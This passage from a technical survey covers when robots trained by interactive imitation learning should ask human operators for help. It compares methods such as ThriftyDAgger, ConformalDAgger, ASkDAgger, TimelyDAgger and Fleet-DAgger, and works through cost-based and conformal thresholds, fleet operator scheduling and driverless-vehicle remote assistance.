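Several teams have compared ThriftyDAgger with their own methods, and it has usually done worse. For example, it performed much worse than AIM in Cai and colleagues' simulations, which used programs as experts.

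In *Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning*, Liu, Dass and colleagues (2023) compared ThriftyDAgger with their own monitor on two simulated and two physical tasks. Their monitor predicts the robot's next ten steps and calls a person if the predicted states look unfamiliar or likely to fail. They kept the number of interventions similar for both methods. The table shows success rates with human help in the third round of training.

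| Task | ThriftyDAgger | Liu and colleagues' monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Nut assembly (simulated) | 88% | 100% |
| Threading (simulated) | 78% | 99% |
| Coffee pod packing (physical) | 58% | 93% |
| Gear assembly (physical) | 70% | 83% |

Nut assembly is similar to the ring task. ThriftyDAgger's 88% success rate there matches the rate Hoque and colleagues reported during training, so falling short of its perfect score with human help isn't necessarily a failure to reproduce their results. The lower rates on the physical tasks are more worrying, though only one person operated the robot for each task.

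Liu and colleagues found that the Q-values tended to rise as the robot made progress, so a fixed threshold led to false alarms early in the task and missed failures near the end. Some of this would happen even with a perfect estimate. If a policy succeeds 24% of the time, its average failure risk at the first step is 76%, before it has done anything wrong. The risk falls as the robot gets past the hard parts. An operator who takes over early may have to do most of the task before the risk drops below the median, which could be one reason the interventions were so long.

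The novelty score caused false alarms too, especially when the robot was grasping or releasing an object, where the demonstrations varied. In *PATO*, Dass, Pertsch and colleagues (2022) had a related problem with a set of kitchen tasks. ThriftyDAgger's original kind of policy couldn't learn from such varied demonstrations, so they replaced it with one that first predicts a subgoal and then the actions to reach it.

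In *Reward-DAgger*, Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık (2026) came closer to separating the effect of when operators help from the effect of how much data they provide. They used π0.5 on a real robot arm and collected the same amount of operator data for each method, 1,500 steps in each of two rounds. Their own rule uses a vision-language model to estimate progress from camera images and calls a person when progress drops or stalls. The table shows success rates without human help, each from 20 trials.

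| Task | Before training | ThriftyDAgger | Diff-DAgger | Reward-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack two blocks | 65% | 55% | 70% | 80% |
| Put a marker in a cup | 20% | 25% | 40% | 40% |
| Move bread from toaster to bowl | 35% | 50% | 30% | 45% |
| Empty a basket | 75% | 80% | 80% | 90% |

ThriftyDAgger's policies improved from 39 to 42 successes in 80 trials. Reward-DAgger's reached 51, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −4 to 26 percentage points, so even the pooled results don't show which method is better. The operator kept control until the end of the episode in this test, so it never used ThriftyDAgger's return rule.

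Li and colleagues report that ThriftyDAgger often called for help during runs that were going well, especially in the early rounds. They scored each method by dividing its success rate with help by one plus the share of episodes in which the robot called for help. A robot that called at the start of every episode, and whose operator always succeeded, would score 0.5. ThriftyDAgger averaged 0.52 across the four tasks and three versions of the policy, and Reward-DAgger averaged 0.63.

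## Setting the thresholds

ThriftyDAgger sets its handover thresholds according to how often the robot may call a human, without accounting for how bad a failure would be. A designer who can put numbers on the burden of helping and the harm from a failure can calculate the threshold from those instead.

### From costs to a threshold

Let p be the probability that the robot fails if it continues alone, and pₕ the probability that the task fails even with help. Help costs H and a failure costs F, both in the same unit, such as minutes of somebody's time. The expected cost is pF without help and H + pₕF with it, so asking is cheaper when

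p > pₕ + H/F

Suppose help takes 1 minute, a failure adds 20 minutes, and 5% of tasks fail even with help. The threshold for asking is then a failure risk of 0.05 + 1/20, or 10%. At a risk of 30%, continuing loses 6 minutes on average and asking loses 2. At a risk of 8%, continuing loses 1.6 minutes, which is less than the 2 lost by asking.

*PACT* (2026), a paper on robots that ask people questions during shared tasks, sets its threshold at H/F, which assumes that help always works. In the example, this would lower the threshold to 5%, so the robot would ask for help at a risk of 8%, even though continuing has a lower expected loss.

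The chance of failing with help can also depend on the robot. In *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026), a robot that has just failed can either try the repair that fits its own diagnosis or ask a person first. The person's answer is correct 80% of the time, uninformative 15% of the time and wrong 5% of the time. If a is the probability that the robot's diagnosis is right, the expected loss is 11 − 10a for acting and 6 − 1.5a for asking. The loss from asking also falls as a rises, because the robot relies on its own diagnosis when the answer is uninformative. The two losses are equal at a = 0.59, so the robot should ask if its diagnosis is less reliable than that.

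In such cases it is easier to compare the gain from help, p − pₕ, with H/F. *Practice Is Not Free* (2026) does this with times measured on a real robot that practises tasks and can ask a person to reset the scene after a failed attempt. A success took about 50 seconds of robot time, and a requested reset took 8.8 seconds of human time. If human and robot time are worth the same, a reset is worthwhile when it raises the chance of success by more than 8.8/50, or about 18 percentage points. If human time is worth three times as much, the gain must exceed 53 points.

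### What the cost rule leaves out

The rule needs calibrated probabilities. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) defines calibration in terms of task success, so a robot should succeed in 80% of the trials where it reports 80% confidence. The large policies in that work did not meet this standard. Proposed remedies include combining the policy's confidence over several wordings of the same instruction and rescaling the confidence to fit recorded results. *VLAConf* (2026) describes a method that scores how well the policy's internal features match successful demonstrations, then uses recorded outcomes to turn that score into a probability.

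A designer can also choose a threshold without turning the score into a probability, by trying many thresholds on recorded cases and keeping the one with the lowest combined penalty for errors and requests for help. *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy* (2026) does this for an uncertainty score between 0 and 1. When the penalty for an error was only slightly larger than the penalty for a request, the best threshold was 1.0, so the robot never asked for help. When it was 20 times as large, the best threshold was 0.236. This calculation also leaves out failures that happen despite help.

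The cost rule also ignores the option of asking later, because it compares asking now only with never asking. Suppose the current risk is 12%, just above the threshold. One step later, the robot will learn whether the risk has dropped to 2%, which has an 80% chance, or risen to 52%, which has a 20% chance. Asking now loses 2 minutes on average. Waiting, and asking only if the risk rises, loses 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 2, or 0.72 minutes. But this assumes that help works as well one step later. If the delay raised the failure rate with help from 5% to 40%, waiting would lose 2.12 minutes, and the robot should ask at once.

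### Errors per step and errors per episode

Costs usually arise once per episode, but a switching rule makes a decision at every step. If a threshold gives a false alarm at 1% of steps, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a 100-step episode is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Keeping false alarms to 5% of 100-step episodes would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.05% per step. Thresholds based on a percentile of single steps, such as those in ThriftyDAgger and AutoIntervene, don't set the false-alarm rate per episode.

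In practice, a robot's situation changes little from one step to the next, so the steps are not independent. If the score stayed constant for ten steps at a time, an episode would contain only ten independent chances of a false alarm, and 9.6% of episodes would have one. If the score never changed within an episode, the figure would be 1%. One therefore cannot reliably estimate the rate per episode from the rate per step without knowing how the steps are related.

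Calibrating on whole episodes solves this problem. An episode has an alarm exactly when its highest score exceeds the threshold, so the designer can record the highest score in each successful episode and set the threshold from those values. The designer doesn't need to model the correlation between steps, because the recorded episodes already include it. Zhao and colleagues set TimelyDAgger's starting threshold this way.

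Requiring several high scores in a row also reduces false alarms, but correlation between steps limits the benefit. If steps were independent and each had a 1% false alarm rate, three false alarms in a row would occur in about one 100-step episode in 10,000. If high scores last for ten steps, the requirement removes almost none of them. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) sets its threshold to allow a small fixed share of successful episodes to raise a false alarm, and requires the score to stay above that threshold for several frames.

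### Conformal prediction

With few episodes, the highest scores seen so far may be unusually low or high by chance. Conformal prediction is a way of choosing the threshold that allows for this. Here it is with invented scores:

1. The user chooses the highest acceptable false-alarm rate per successful episode, α. Here it is 20%.
2. The policy runs without help until it has n successful episodes that played no part in training the score. Here n is 9.
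3. The computer records the highest score in each episode and sorts them: 0.21, 0.24, 0.28, 0.30, 0.33, 0.37, 0.41, 0.48, 0.90.
4. It calculates k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up to a whole number. Here k is 10 × 0.8 = 8.
5. The threshold is the kth smallest score, 0.48.

Now suppose the robot completes a tenth successful episode under the same conditions. That episode's highest score is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to tenth among the highest scores of all ten episodes. It causes a false alarm only if it ranks first or second, which has a 2/10, or 20%, chance of happening.

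The argument doesn't depend on how the scores are distributed. It requires only that the episodes be exchangeable, meaning that they are equally likely to occur in any order. An episode from a new kitchen or a new policy doesn't meet this condition.

The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets. With nine episodes, there is about a 7% chance that the threshold is so low that the true false-alarm rate exceeds 40%. More episodes make this less likely. They also allow stricter targets, because α can't be smaller than 1/(n + 1) with n episodes. A 10% target needs at least 9 episodes, and a 1% target needs at least 99. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) had only five calibration runs on a real robot, too few for a 10% target, so it used a 50% target instead.

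The guarantee also does not cover missed failures. Conformal prediction sets the rate of false alarms, but the share of failures caught depends on the quality of the score. A score made of random numbers would satisfy the guarantee and catch only about 20% of failures at this setting.

A single threshold must be high enough for the moments when the score normally peaks, so it may miss an unusually high score when scores are normally lower. Römer and colleagues let FIPER's thresholds vary over the episode because its scores are often lowest at the start. They use some of the successful runs to find the average score at each time and the rest to set how far above that average the threshold sits. The bound still covers the whole episode.

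### Controlling queries with CRSAIL

The per-step rate is the right one to control if the expert labels single states after the episode, since each label takes about the same effort. Firouzkouhi, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2025) designed CRSAIL for this situation in *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction*. The policy runs to the end of the episode without a takeover, and the expert then labels only the novel states. A state's novelty score is its distance to its fifth-nearest neighbour among the states the expert has already labelled.

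The computer sets the threshold by running the initial policy for some episodes and applying steps 4 and 5 above to the scores of all the states the policy visits. Here α is the share of states that the expert should label.

Firouzkouhi and colleagues tested the method on three simulated tasks: balancing a double pendulum, pushing an object with an arm, and making a one-legged robot hop. A trained program served as the expert. The table shows each method's total queries as a share of DAgger's.

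| Task | EnsembleDAgger | ThriftyDAgger | CRSAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double pendulum | 10% | 10% | 3% |
| Pushing | 54% | 65% | 28% |
| Hopping | 86% | 28% | 37% |

CRSAIL's policies reached 95% of the expert's reward in every run on the first two tasks and in 24 of 25 runs on the third. The demonstrations for the hopping task included falls, so a familiar state could still be bad, and ThriftyDAgger needed fewer queries than CRSAIL on that task.

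Much of the reduction in queries comes after the policy has learned the task. On the pushing task, CRSAIL made 48% fewer queries in total than EnsembleDAgger, but only about 27% fewer before the policy matched the expert. Avoiding the later queries still matters if nobody knows when to stop training.

α was also a poor predictor of the number of queries. It was set to 0.93 for the first two tasks and 0.95 for hopping, which would mean labelling nearly every state. The shares actually labelled were far lower, because the labelled data grew and the improving policy visited more familiar states. With α = 0.5 on the pushing task, only 60% to 80% of runs reached the expert's level. Firouzkouhi and colleagues call the guarantee an idealised reference, since the policy keeps changing and neighbouring states are correlated.

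They chose not to recalibrate the threshold after each round, because a threshold that always marks a fixed share of recent states, as AIM's does, would prevent queries from becoming less frequent.

### Acting, asking or handing over

*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* uses conformal prediction to choose between three responses. The policy proposes ten action sequences, and a world model predicts the outcome of each. A vision-language model then estimates the probability that the user wants each distinct outcome, and the probability that the user wants "none of the above".

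For calibration, the researchers recorded 80 runs, each with two or three such decisions, and labelled every correct option. A run's score is 1 minus the lowest probability that the model gave to any correct option at any decision. This is the same worst-moment approach as using an episode's highest score. With a target of 85%, the threshold is the 69th smallest of the 80 scores. If that were 0.7, for example, the robot would keep every option with a probability of at least 0.3:

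- If one action is left, the robot carries it out.
- If several options are left, it asks the user a question.
- If only "none of the above" is left, it asks the operator to take over.

On a real cup-moving task with 20 ambiguous instructions, such as "move the cup to a bin", an earlier method without calibration carried out a wrong action 8 times, while the calibrated system did so twice. Calibration alone may not explain the difference, because the calibrated system also computed the probabilities differently and could ask questions.

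Intervention rates were low in simulation as well as on the two real tasks. When the simulated robot had to fit a nut over a peg, the rate was 0.058, compared with 0.20 for HG-DAgger and 0.27 for EnsembleDAgger. Each question counts as a single step of operator control, however long the operator takes to answer, so these rates probably understate the operator's effort.

The guarantee covers whether the correct options stay on the list, and it assumes the world model's predictions are accurate. After further training on operator corrections, the system succeeded in 85% of the cup trials. The rates on the other two tasks were slightly below the target, which the researchers attribute to the difficulty of predicting precise contact.

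### When the policy or the surroundings change

Retraining breaks exchangeability because the new policy produces a different kind of episode. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* therefore recalibrates after training, which requires new labels.

A change in conditions has the same effect. *EgoOddball* (2026) tested an alarm based only on elapsed time, which went off if an episode outlasted 95% of the successful calibration episodes. On FIPER's block-sorting task, it went off in 16.1% of new successes, compared with the roughly 5% one might expect. Römer and colleagues had changed the blocks and boxes in most of the test episodes for that task, which may be part of the reason.

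One correction is to add a margin to the threshold. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) limits how far a policy update can raise the score:

new threshold = old threshold + β × (largest change in the policy's actions)

Here β bounds how strongly the surroundings react to the change. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) uses a similar margin. Both works are about planning and control, where a higher threshold makes the robot more cautious, for example by keeping it further from other vehicles. In a failure alarm, a higher threshold makes the robot less cautious. The limit on false alarms still holds, but the robot misses more failures. The largest change in a neural network's actions is also hard to bound usefully.

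Even a new threshold can make the data used to set it out of date. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) describes a controller whose safety margins come from recorded encounters with other agents. Once the controller uses those margins, the other agents react differently than they did in the recordings. The paper proposes looking for margins that are still correct after the other agents have reacted to them.

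*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) divides the other corrections into two families. One family reweights the calibration data in advance. For example, if cluttered tables are twice as common in deployment as in calibration, each cluttered episode counts double. This requires knowing how much more likely each situation has become, which is very hard to estimate for camera images. The other family adjusts the threshold as results come in.

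### Correcting the threshold during use

ConformalDAgger, which Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, developed, belongs to the second family. It puts an interval around each action the robot proposes and tries to make the interval wide enough to include the expert's action 90% of the time. Whenever the expert acts, the width q changes:

new q = q + (γ/p)(miss − α)

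Here "miss" is 1 if the expert's action is outside the interval and 0 otherwise, α is 0.1, γ sets the step size, and p is the probability of seeing the expert's action at that step. Dividing by p compensates for the steps at which the expert doesn't act. With γ = 0.01 and p = 0.2, a miss widens the interval by 0.045 and a hit narrows it by 0.005. Nine hits cancel one miss, so the width settles where about 10% of actions are misses. The robot asks for help when the interval is wider than a fixed limit.

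This guarantee does not require exchangeability, but it applies only to the average over a very long run. Zhao, Simmons and colleagues acknowledge that real deployments are finite.

In a simulated task, the expert suddenly changed where a cup should go. With ConformalDAgger, the expert's share of the steps rose from about 20% to about 60%, while with EnsembleDAgger it stayed near 30%. The extra help let the policy learn the new goal faster. When the expert didn't change, ConformalDAgger asked for about as much help as most of the other methods.

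It also had no clear advantage when the robot's starting position changed instead of the expert's goal. That makes sense because the width depends on recent disagreements with the expert, not on the current state. A robot that enters an unfamiliar state after a series of hits still has a narrow interval.

The monitor in *Streaming Failure Forecasting* updates a failure threshold after each successful episode. In simulation, 8.2% to 8.9% of successful episodes had false alarms, compared with 8.2% to 23.2% for SAFE's fixed thresholds. When several changes combined and failures became common, the false-alarm rate rose to between 19% and 37%.

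When the researchers updated the threshold only after successful episodes, the monitor flagged 94% of failing episodes by the time they ended. When they also updated it after failures, the high scores from those failures raised the threshold, and the monitor flagged only 29%.

Handovers make such updates harder because once a human takes over, the system can't observe whether the robot would have succeeded alone. If the system recalibrates only on episodes that the robot finished alone, every score in the new calibration set is below the old threshold. Each recalibration therefore lowers the threshold, and the robot hands over control more and more often. TimelyDAgger recovers some of the missing information by checking the expert's first movements.

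### ASkDAgger: holding a chosen rate

ASkDAgger, by Luijkx and colleagues, has the opposite gap in its data. It lacks labels for whether the plans the robot carried out without asking for help were right. When the robot does ask, it shows the operator its planned action, such as where it will pick up and place an object. The operator can approve or correct the plan, and that response labels the plan as right or wrong.

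The user chooses one of three targets:

- **Sensitivity**, the same as recall: the share of wrong plans that the robot asks about.
- **Specificity**: the share of correct plans that it carries out without asking.
- **Minimum success rate**: the share of tasks that the robot and the operator together should complete.

The system then adjusts its threshold at each decision:

1. It takes recent uncertainty scores, along with the operator's verdicts where there are any.
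2. It corrects the older scores for the trend over time, since uncertainty falls as the policy learns.
3. It fits a curve that gives the probability of a wrong plan at each level of uncertainty.
4. It uses the curve to draw a random verdict for each plan that the operator didn't see.
5. It finds the threshold that would have met the target. It repeats steps 4 and 5 several times and takes the median.

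The robot also asks at random some of the time, so that the curve includes plans it was confident about. If it asks at random with probability r and the threshold catches a share s of wrong plans, the total sensitivity is s + r(1 − s). With r = 0.2 and a target of 0.9, the threshold has to catch only 87.5% of wrong plans. The total can't go below r, so a target of 0.1 would be impossible to meet.

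*PARTNR* (Luijkx, Ajanović and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier system that moved the threshold in proportion to the gap between the desired and the estimated sensitivity. (The published formula seems to have the wrong sign, since it makes the robot ask less when it has missed too many errors.) The operator also had to watch the robot and correct mistakes it had not asked about. ASkDAgger avoids the need for this supervision by filling in the missing verdicts.

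Luijkx and colleagues tested the threshold most thoroughly on recognising handwritten digits, with r = 0.1. The target sensitivity was 0.9, and the average achieved was 0.899. Without the random verdicts from step 4, the average fell to 0.628, because most of the known verdicts came from uncertain cases. Sensitivity also stayed close to 0.9 on four simulated picking and placing tasks and a real engine-assembly task.

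In the simulated tasks, ASkDAgger's policies performed at least as well as those of SafeDAgger and ThriftyDAgger, with fewer full corrections from the operator. This doesn't show that its threshold is better, because a version with the same kind of threshold, but without training on approved or relabelled plans, also needed more corrections than ASkDAgger.

A system can also meet a sensitivity target but ask far too often. In the digit test with a target of 0.9, the published figures imply a specificity of about 0.55, so the system asked for help in about 45% of the cases it had right. Suppose a robot with the same rates makes 1,000 plans, of which 20 are wrong. It asks for help with about 18 of the wrong plans and 445 of the correct ones. If each question takes 1 minute, each failure takes 20 and help always works, the 463 questions and 2 missed failures take 503 minutes in total. If the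 robot never asked, the 20 failures would take 400 minutes. Setting a minimum success rate of 98% instead would avoid the excess questions, because the robot already meets that target alone and would ask only its random questions.

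## When asking for help is worth the operator's time

A robot can know its failure risk exactly and still waste the operator's time. Asking achieves nothing if the operator can't solve the problem, is busy or arrives too late. The cost rule for setting thresholds already covers the first case, because it compares the drop in failure risk that help brings, p − pₕ, with H/F, the cost of helping divided by the cost of a failure. To cover the other two, let w be the probability that the operator responds in time. If a late response costs the operator as much as a prompt one, asking is worthwhile when

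w(p − pₕ)F > H

Suppose the robot has a 30% risk of failing, help would cut this to 5%, a failure wastes 20 minutes, and help takes 1 minute. The left side is then 5w minutes, so asking is worthwhile only if the operator responds in time in more than 20% of cases. If help would cut the risk only to 27%, the left side is at most 0.6 minutes, which is less than the 1 minute help takes, so the robot shouldn't ask however quickly the operator responds.

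### Learning when help is useful

Designers rarely know pₕ or w in advance, but a robot can learn when to ask for help from what happened after earlier requests. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) trained a help-seeking policy this way. Their robot explores tunnels and other difficult terrain, and otherwise uses ordinary mapping and planning software. At each step, the policy chooses whether to carry on or alert the operator, who can ignore the alert. If the robot gets stuck or keeps covering the same ground, the operator can place a waypoint, a spot on the map for it to head for.

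The help-seeking policy takes in a recent history of the robot's speed, change in position, explored area and time since the last alert, along with maps of how hard the nearby ground is to cross. The history shows whether the robot has only just slowed down or has been stuck for a while. A shared network turns all this into features, and three branches use them:

- The first estimates the value of carrying on and the value of alerting. The robot takes the option with the higher value.
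- The second predicts how much progress the robot will make alone, on a scale from 0 to 1. Its training labels come from stretches when the robot wasn't following an operator's waypoint.
- The third predicts how useful help will be, also from 0 to 1. Its labels come from the area the robot explored after past interventions.

Training the network to make the two predictions forces the shared features to carry information that the first branch needs. The predictions don't trigger alerts.

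The reward has these parts:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Explored area grows during a step | +1 |
| Explored area doesn't grow during a step | −1 |
| Alert, the operator helps, and explored area grows by Δ | 1 + 10/(1 + e^(−Δ)) |
| Alert, the operator helps, but explored area doesn't grow | −1 |
| Alert, nobody helps, and the robot makes progress anyway | −1 |
| Alert, nobody helps, and the robot stays stuck | +1 |

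Successful help earns between 6 and 11 points. The formula doesn't subtract the progress the robot would have made alone, so a waypoint for a robot that was already doing well still earns at least 6 points. It also doesn't deduct points for the operator's time.

Jiang and colleagues trained the policy offline on records of 134 simulated episodes, without testing its alerts during training. They added interventions generated by a model of how 27 people had placed waypoints, and used conservative Q-learning, which lowers the estimated value of choices that are rare in the records.

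In simulation, the robot explored more area under the learned policy than under a fixed rule that sent an alert when the robot had barely moved for 12 seconds or had explored nothing new for 10. With simulated expert operators, it explored 232 m² under the learned policy and 199 m² under the fixed rule. With simulated novices, it explored 217 m² and 190 m². A much simpler rule, which asked for help whenever predicted progress was below 0.2 and predicted usefulness was above 0.2, reached 219 m² with experts and 205 m² with novices. The two predictions alone therefore account for more than half of the learned policy's gain over the fixed rule.

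Progress after an alert doesn't prove that the help caused it, because the robot might have freed itself. To check this, Jiang and colleagues picked 40 robot states at random and replayed each one twice in the simulator, once with an intervention and once without. On average, the robot explored 7.7 m² more with help (95% confidence interval 6.5 to 9.0). This is close to measuring p − pₕ directly, with explored area in place of the chance of failure. It shows that help was useful on average in those states. Showing that the policy asks at the right moments would also require comparing the benefit of help in states where it asks with the benefit in states where it doesn't.

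### Twenty people supervising a walking robot

Jiang and colleagues then asked 20 people, mostly novices, to supervise Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics, as it explored an outdoor area. Each person did three ten-minute sessions in random order: one without alerts, one with the fixed rule and one with the learned policy. Throughout, they also had to check photographs of objects the robot had detected and accept or reject its labels.

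| | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explored area | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Alerts per session | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by help and progress | – | 47% | 63% |
| Time from alert to recovery | – | 14.0 s | 11.0 s |
| Workload (NASA-TLX questionnaire) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |
| Trust in the robot | 3.35 | 3.73 | 3.48 |

The robot explored 14% more with the learned policy than with the fixed rule, although it sent 37% fewer alerts. Multiplying the averages gives roughly 8 successful and 9 unsuccessful alerts per session under the fixed rule, compared with 7 successful and 4 unsuccessful under the learned policy. The reduction therefore came mostly from unsuccessful alerts.

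Workload was significantly lower with the learned policy than in either of the other conditions. Participants said alerts were most useful while they were busy checking photographs. The differences in trust and recovery time were not statistically significant, and participants rated the two kinds of alert about equally useful. Jiang and colleagues suggest that trust was slightly higher with the fixed rule because it reacts to things people can see, such as the robot stopping.

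The predictions were learned in simulation but stayed accurate outdoors, with a typical error of about 0.1. But the policy has no information about what the operator is doing, so it can learn where help tends to be useful but not when the operator is busy with another task. The simulated operators in its tests always responded at once, so those results provide little evidence about w.

### Timing when help also trains the policy

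If the policy will learn from the operator's actions, asking for help can be worth the operator's time even when the rescue alone would not justify it. The value of the request depends on which part of the task the operator's recording covers. In the drawer experiment by Zhao and colleagues, the retrained policy succeeded 42% of the time when the operator took over immediately and 78% when the operator took over at step 80, with equal amounts of operator data.

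To see how timing can matter this much, suppose an episode lasts 200 steps, the policy can handle every step except 100 to 140, and the operator has time for 6,000 actions.

| Takeover at | Recordings | Useful actions in each | Useful actions in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 0 | 30 | 40 | 1,200 |
| Step 80 | 50 | 40 | 2,000 |
| Step 130 | 86 | 10 | 860 |

The takeovers at step 130 also never show how the difficult part begins.

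This reasoning depends on counting the operator's effort in actions. According to *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2025), interactive methods can provably beat behaviour cloning when effort is counted per state and recovering from a mistake is easy, but they can't in general when effort is counted per episode. An operator who has to watch the whole episode anyway is closer to the per-episode case, and gains less from a well-timed takeover.

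Zhao and colleagues propose TimelyDAgger, a method for timing requests for help by monitoring features inside a vision-language-action model. These features pass between the part of the model that interprets the images and the instruction and the part that produces the actions. Zhao and colleagues reason that a strange image may appear long before the robot needs help, while inconsistent actions may appear only after a mistake. In their tests, more of the alarms based on these features came within the preferred time window than alarms based on the inputs or the actions.

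The score uses principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the features vary most across successful demonstrations:

score = ‖(I − P)(z − μ)‖

Here z is the current feature vector, μ is the average feature vector over the demonstrations, and P keeps only the part of a vector that lies along those main directions. The score is the length of the part that P removes. If the features had three numbers and the demonstrations all lay close to a flat sheet, the score would be the distance above or below the sheet. A point close to the sheet would score low even if it were far from μ.

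After each takeover, the threshold goes down if the operator first undoes the robot's last movement, and up if the operator does what the policy would have done. If both happen, the threshold goes down, because the policy may have caused the problem even if its action for recovering from it matches the operator's. Episodes without a takeover leave the threshold unchanged, so if it is so high that the robot never asks for help, it will stay too high.

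Zhao and colleagues tested 15 combinations of task and model, giving each method the same number of expert actions. TimelyDAgger produced the best policy in 13 of them. The table shows the retrained policies' average success rates when they ran without help.

| Model | Complete demonstrations | Stand-in for human gating | Diff-DAgger | TimelyDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 (11 tasks) | 46% | 46% | 52% | 70% |
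| OpenVLA (2 tasks) | 51% | 45% | 39% | 66% |
| X-VLA (2 tasks) | 65% | 56% | 61% | 76% |
| All 15 | 49% | 47% | 52% | 70% |

The stand-in for human gating did worse than complete demonstrations in 12 of the 15 settings, which fits the argument about late takeovers. But these simulations involved no people. The stand-in was a fixed failure rule, and an attentive person might step in sooner. An oracle, a program written for each task, replaced the operator. Zhao and colleagues assumed that it could finish the task from any state where it took over, and it needed no time to react or to work out what was happening. A real operator would need that time, so the best moment to call for help would probably be earlier.

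The tasks also suit a novelty score. Each policy was trained on a narrow range of scenes and then tested with objects moved, turned or replaced, so failures largely coincided with unfamiliar scenes. A policy that keeps failing in familiar scenes would be a harder test of the score.

When a real robot had to plug a cable into a board that had been moved, TimelyDAgger again did best, followed by human gating and then complete demonstrations. That ranking comes from selected runs of 30 consecutive trials per method, so it is weaker evidence than a ranking from all the trials.

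### Several robots sharing a few operators

When several robots share an operator, w depends on what the other robots are doing. In the simplest queueing model, calls arrive at random and the time each one takes varies widely around an average m. If the operator is busy for a share ρ of the time, the average wait is

wait = m · ρ/(1 − ρ)

Suppose each robot calls once an hour and help takes 2 minutes on average. With 10 robots, the operator is busy a third of the time and a robot waits 1 minute on average. With 20 robots the average wait is 4 minutes, and with 27 it is 18 minutes. In a real fleet the wait would be somewhat shorter, because a robot that is already waiting can't call again. If two operators share 40 robots, each has the same workload as one operator with 20, but the average wait falls from 4 minutes to 1.6.

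An operator doesn't have to help robots in the order they ask. Priority should depend partly on how much help would reduce each robot's risk of failure, and the robot with the highest risk may not benefit the most. Suppose help would cut robot A's risk from 95% to 90% and robot B's from 50% to 5%. Helping B would prevent nine times as many failures on average. Priority should also depend on how soon it will be too late to help each robot. A robot that has stopped safely can wait while the operator helps one that is about to drop something.

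In *Fleet-DAgger*, Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022) studied this problem for fleets that learn from the help they get. All the robots share one policy, so a correction for one robot can improve them all. At each step, the system gives every robot a priority score and sends free operators to the robots with the highest scores. An operator must stay with a robot for a minimum time, which prevents rapid switching. A robot with a score of zero gets no help even if an operator is free.

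They measure success by the return on human effort:

return on human effort = (M/N) × (total reward)/(1 + total human time)

M is the number of operators and N the number of robots. In the experiments, each completed task earns a reward of 1, and human time is in units of 100 steps. If 100 robots with 10 operators complete 1,000 tasks using 20,000 steps of help, the result is 0.1 × 1,000/201, or about 0.50. If they complete only 900 tasks but use half as much help, the result rises to 0.89. A fleet that completes fewer tasks can therefore score higher. Whether that is desirable depends on what a completed task is worth compared with the operator's time, which the ratio leaves out.

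Under their own priority rule, C.U.R., operators first help robots that can't continue, such as one that has fallen over, then robots whose policy is uncertain, and then robots at risk of becoming unable to continue. At the start of training, operators leave fallen robots where they are so that they can spend their time teaching the policy.

Hoque and colleagues simulated 100 robots and 10 operators on three tasks: a humanoid walking, a four-legged robot walking, and a robot hand turning a cube. C.U.R.'s return on human effort was up to 8.8 times as high as that of the alternatives. They also ran the trained policies with no help except resets after a failure, and counted completed tasks:

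| Help during training | Humanoid | Four-legged robot | Hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random robots | 746 | 207 | 7,360 |
| Most uncertain robots first (EnsembleDAgger) | 618 | 257 | 3,032 |
| Uncertainty and failure risk combined (ThriftyDAgger) | – | – | 4,296 |
| C.U.R. | 771 | 257 | 6,033 |
| The expert itself | 894 | 293 | 21,609 |

Helping robots chosen at random did surprisingly well and gave the best policy on the hand task. The random rule was adjusted to use about as much human time as C.U.R., but the other two rules were not, so they may have done worse partly because they resulted in less help.

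With one operator for 100 walking robots, the robots fell faster than the operator could reset them. Return on human effort was highest with 10 operators, and 50 operators achieved hardly more than 25 did. On the hand task, giving priority to resets led to more resets, because a robot that gets its cube back can drop it again.

When two people helped four robot arms push blocks in a physical test, C.U.R. had only a small advantage. Hoque and colleagues point out that people often choose arbitrarily between equally good pushes, so the policy can be uncertain when it doesn't need help. Their model also assumes that operators are all alike, always understand the situation and can switch robots without delay. In the simulations, operators had to stay for only five steps. With real people, the time lost in switching could easily outweigh such short visits, as it can in the formula for operator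 burden.

### How driverless vehicles ask for help

The largest fleets that share remote operators are on public roads. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their driverless vehicles use remote assistance. All seven refused to disclose how often operators step in, according to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026).

Their replies describe several ways to cope when no operator is free. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, requires a truck to stay safe if nobody answers, for example by pulling off the freeway. Zoox monitors how busy its operators are and can add operators or reduce the number of robotaxis available. Tesla's operators work through a queue of requests and, as a last resort, can drive a car themselves at up to 10 mph.

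At Waymo, a request for help normally leads to advice rather than a handover. The car sends a question when a situation is ambiguous, even if it could confidently proceed. Any available agent with the right certification can answer, which takes seconds on average. The car keeps driving while it waits and can reject the advice. According to Waymo's reply to the senator, it usually resolves the question itself before the answer arrives.

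Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February 2026 about 70 agents were on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per agent. The vehicles completed more than 400,000 rides and four million miles a week. Having 70 agents on duty at all times provides about 11,800 hours of work a week, which is at most 1.8 minutes per ride on average. The actual average must be lower because the 70 include staff who deal with crashes and emergency services.

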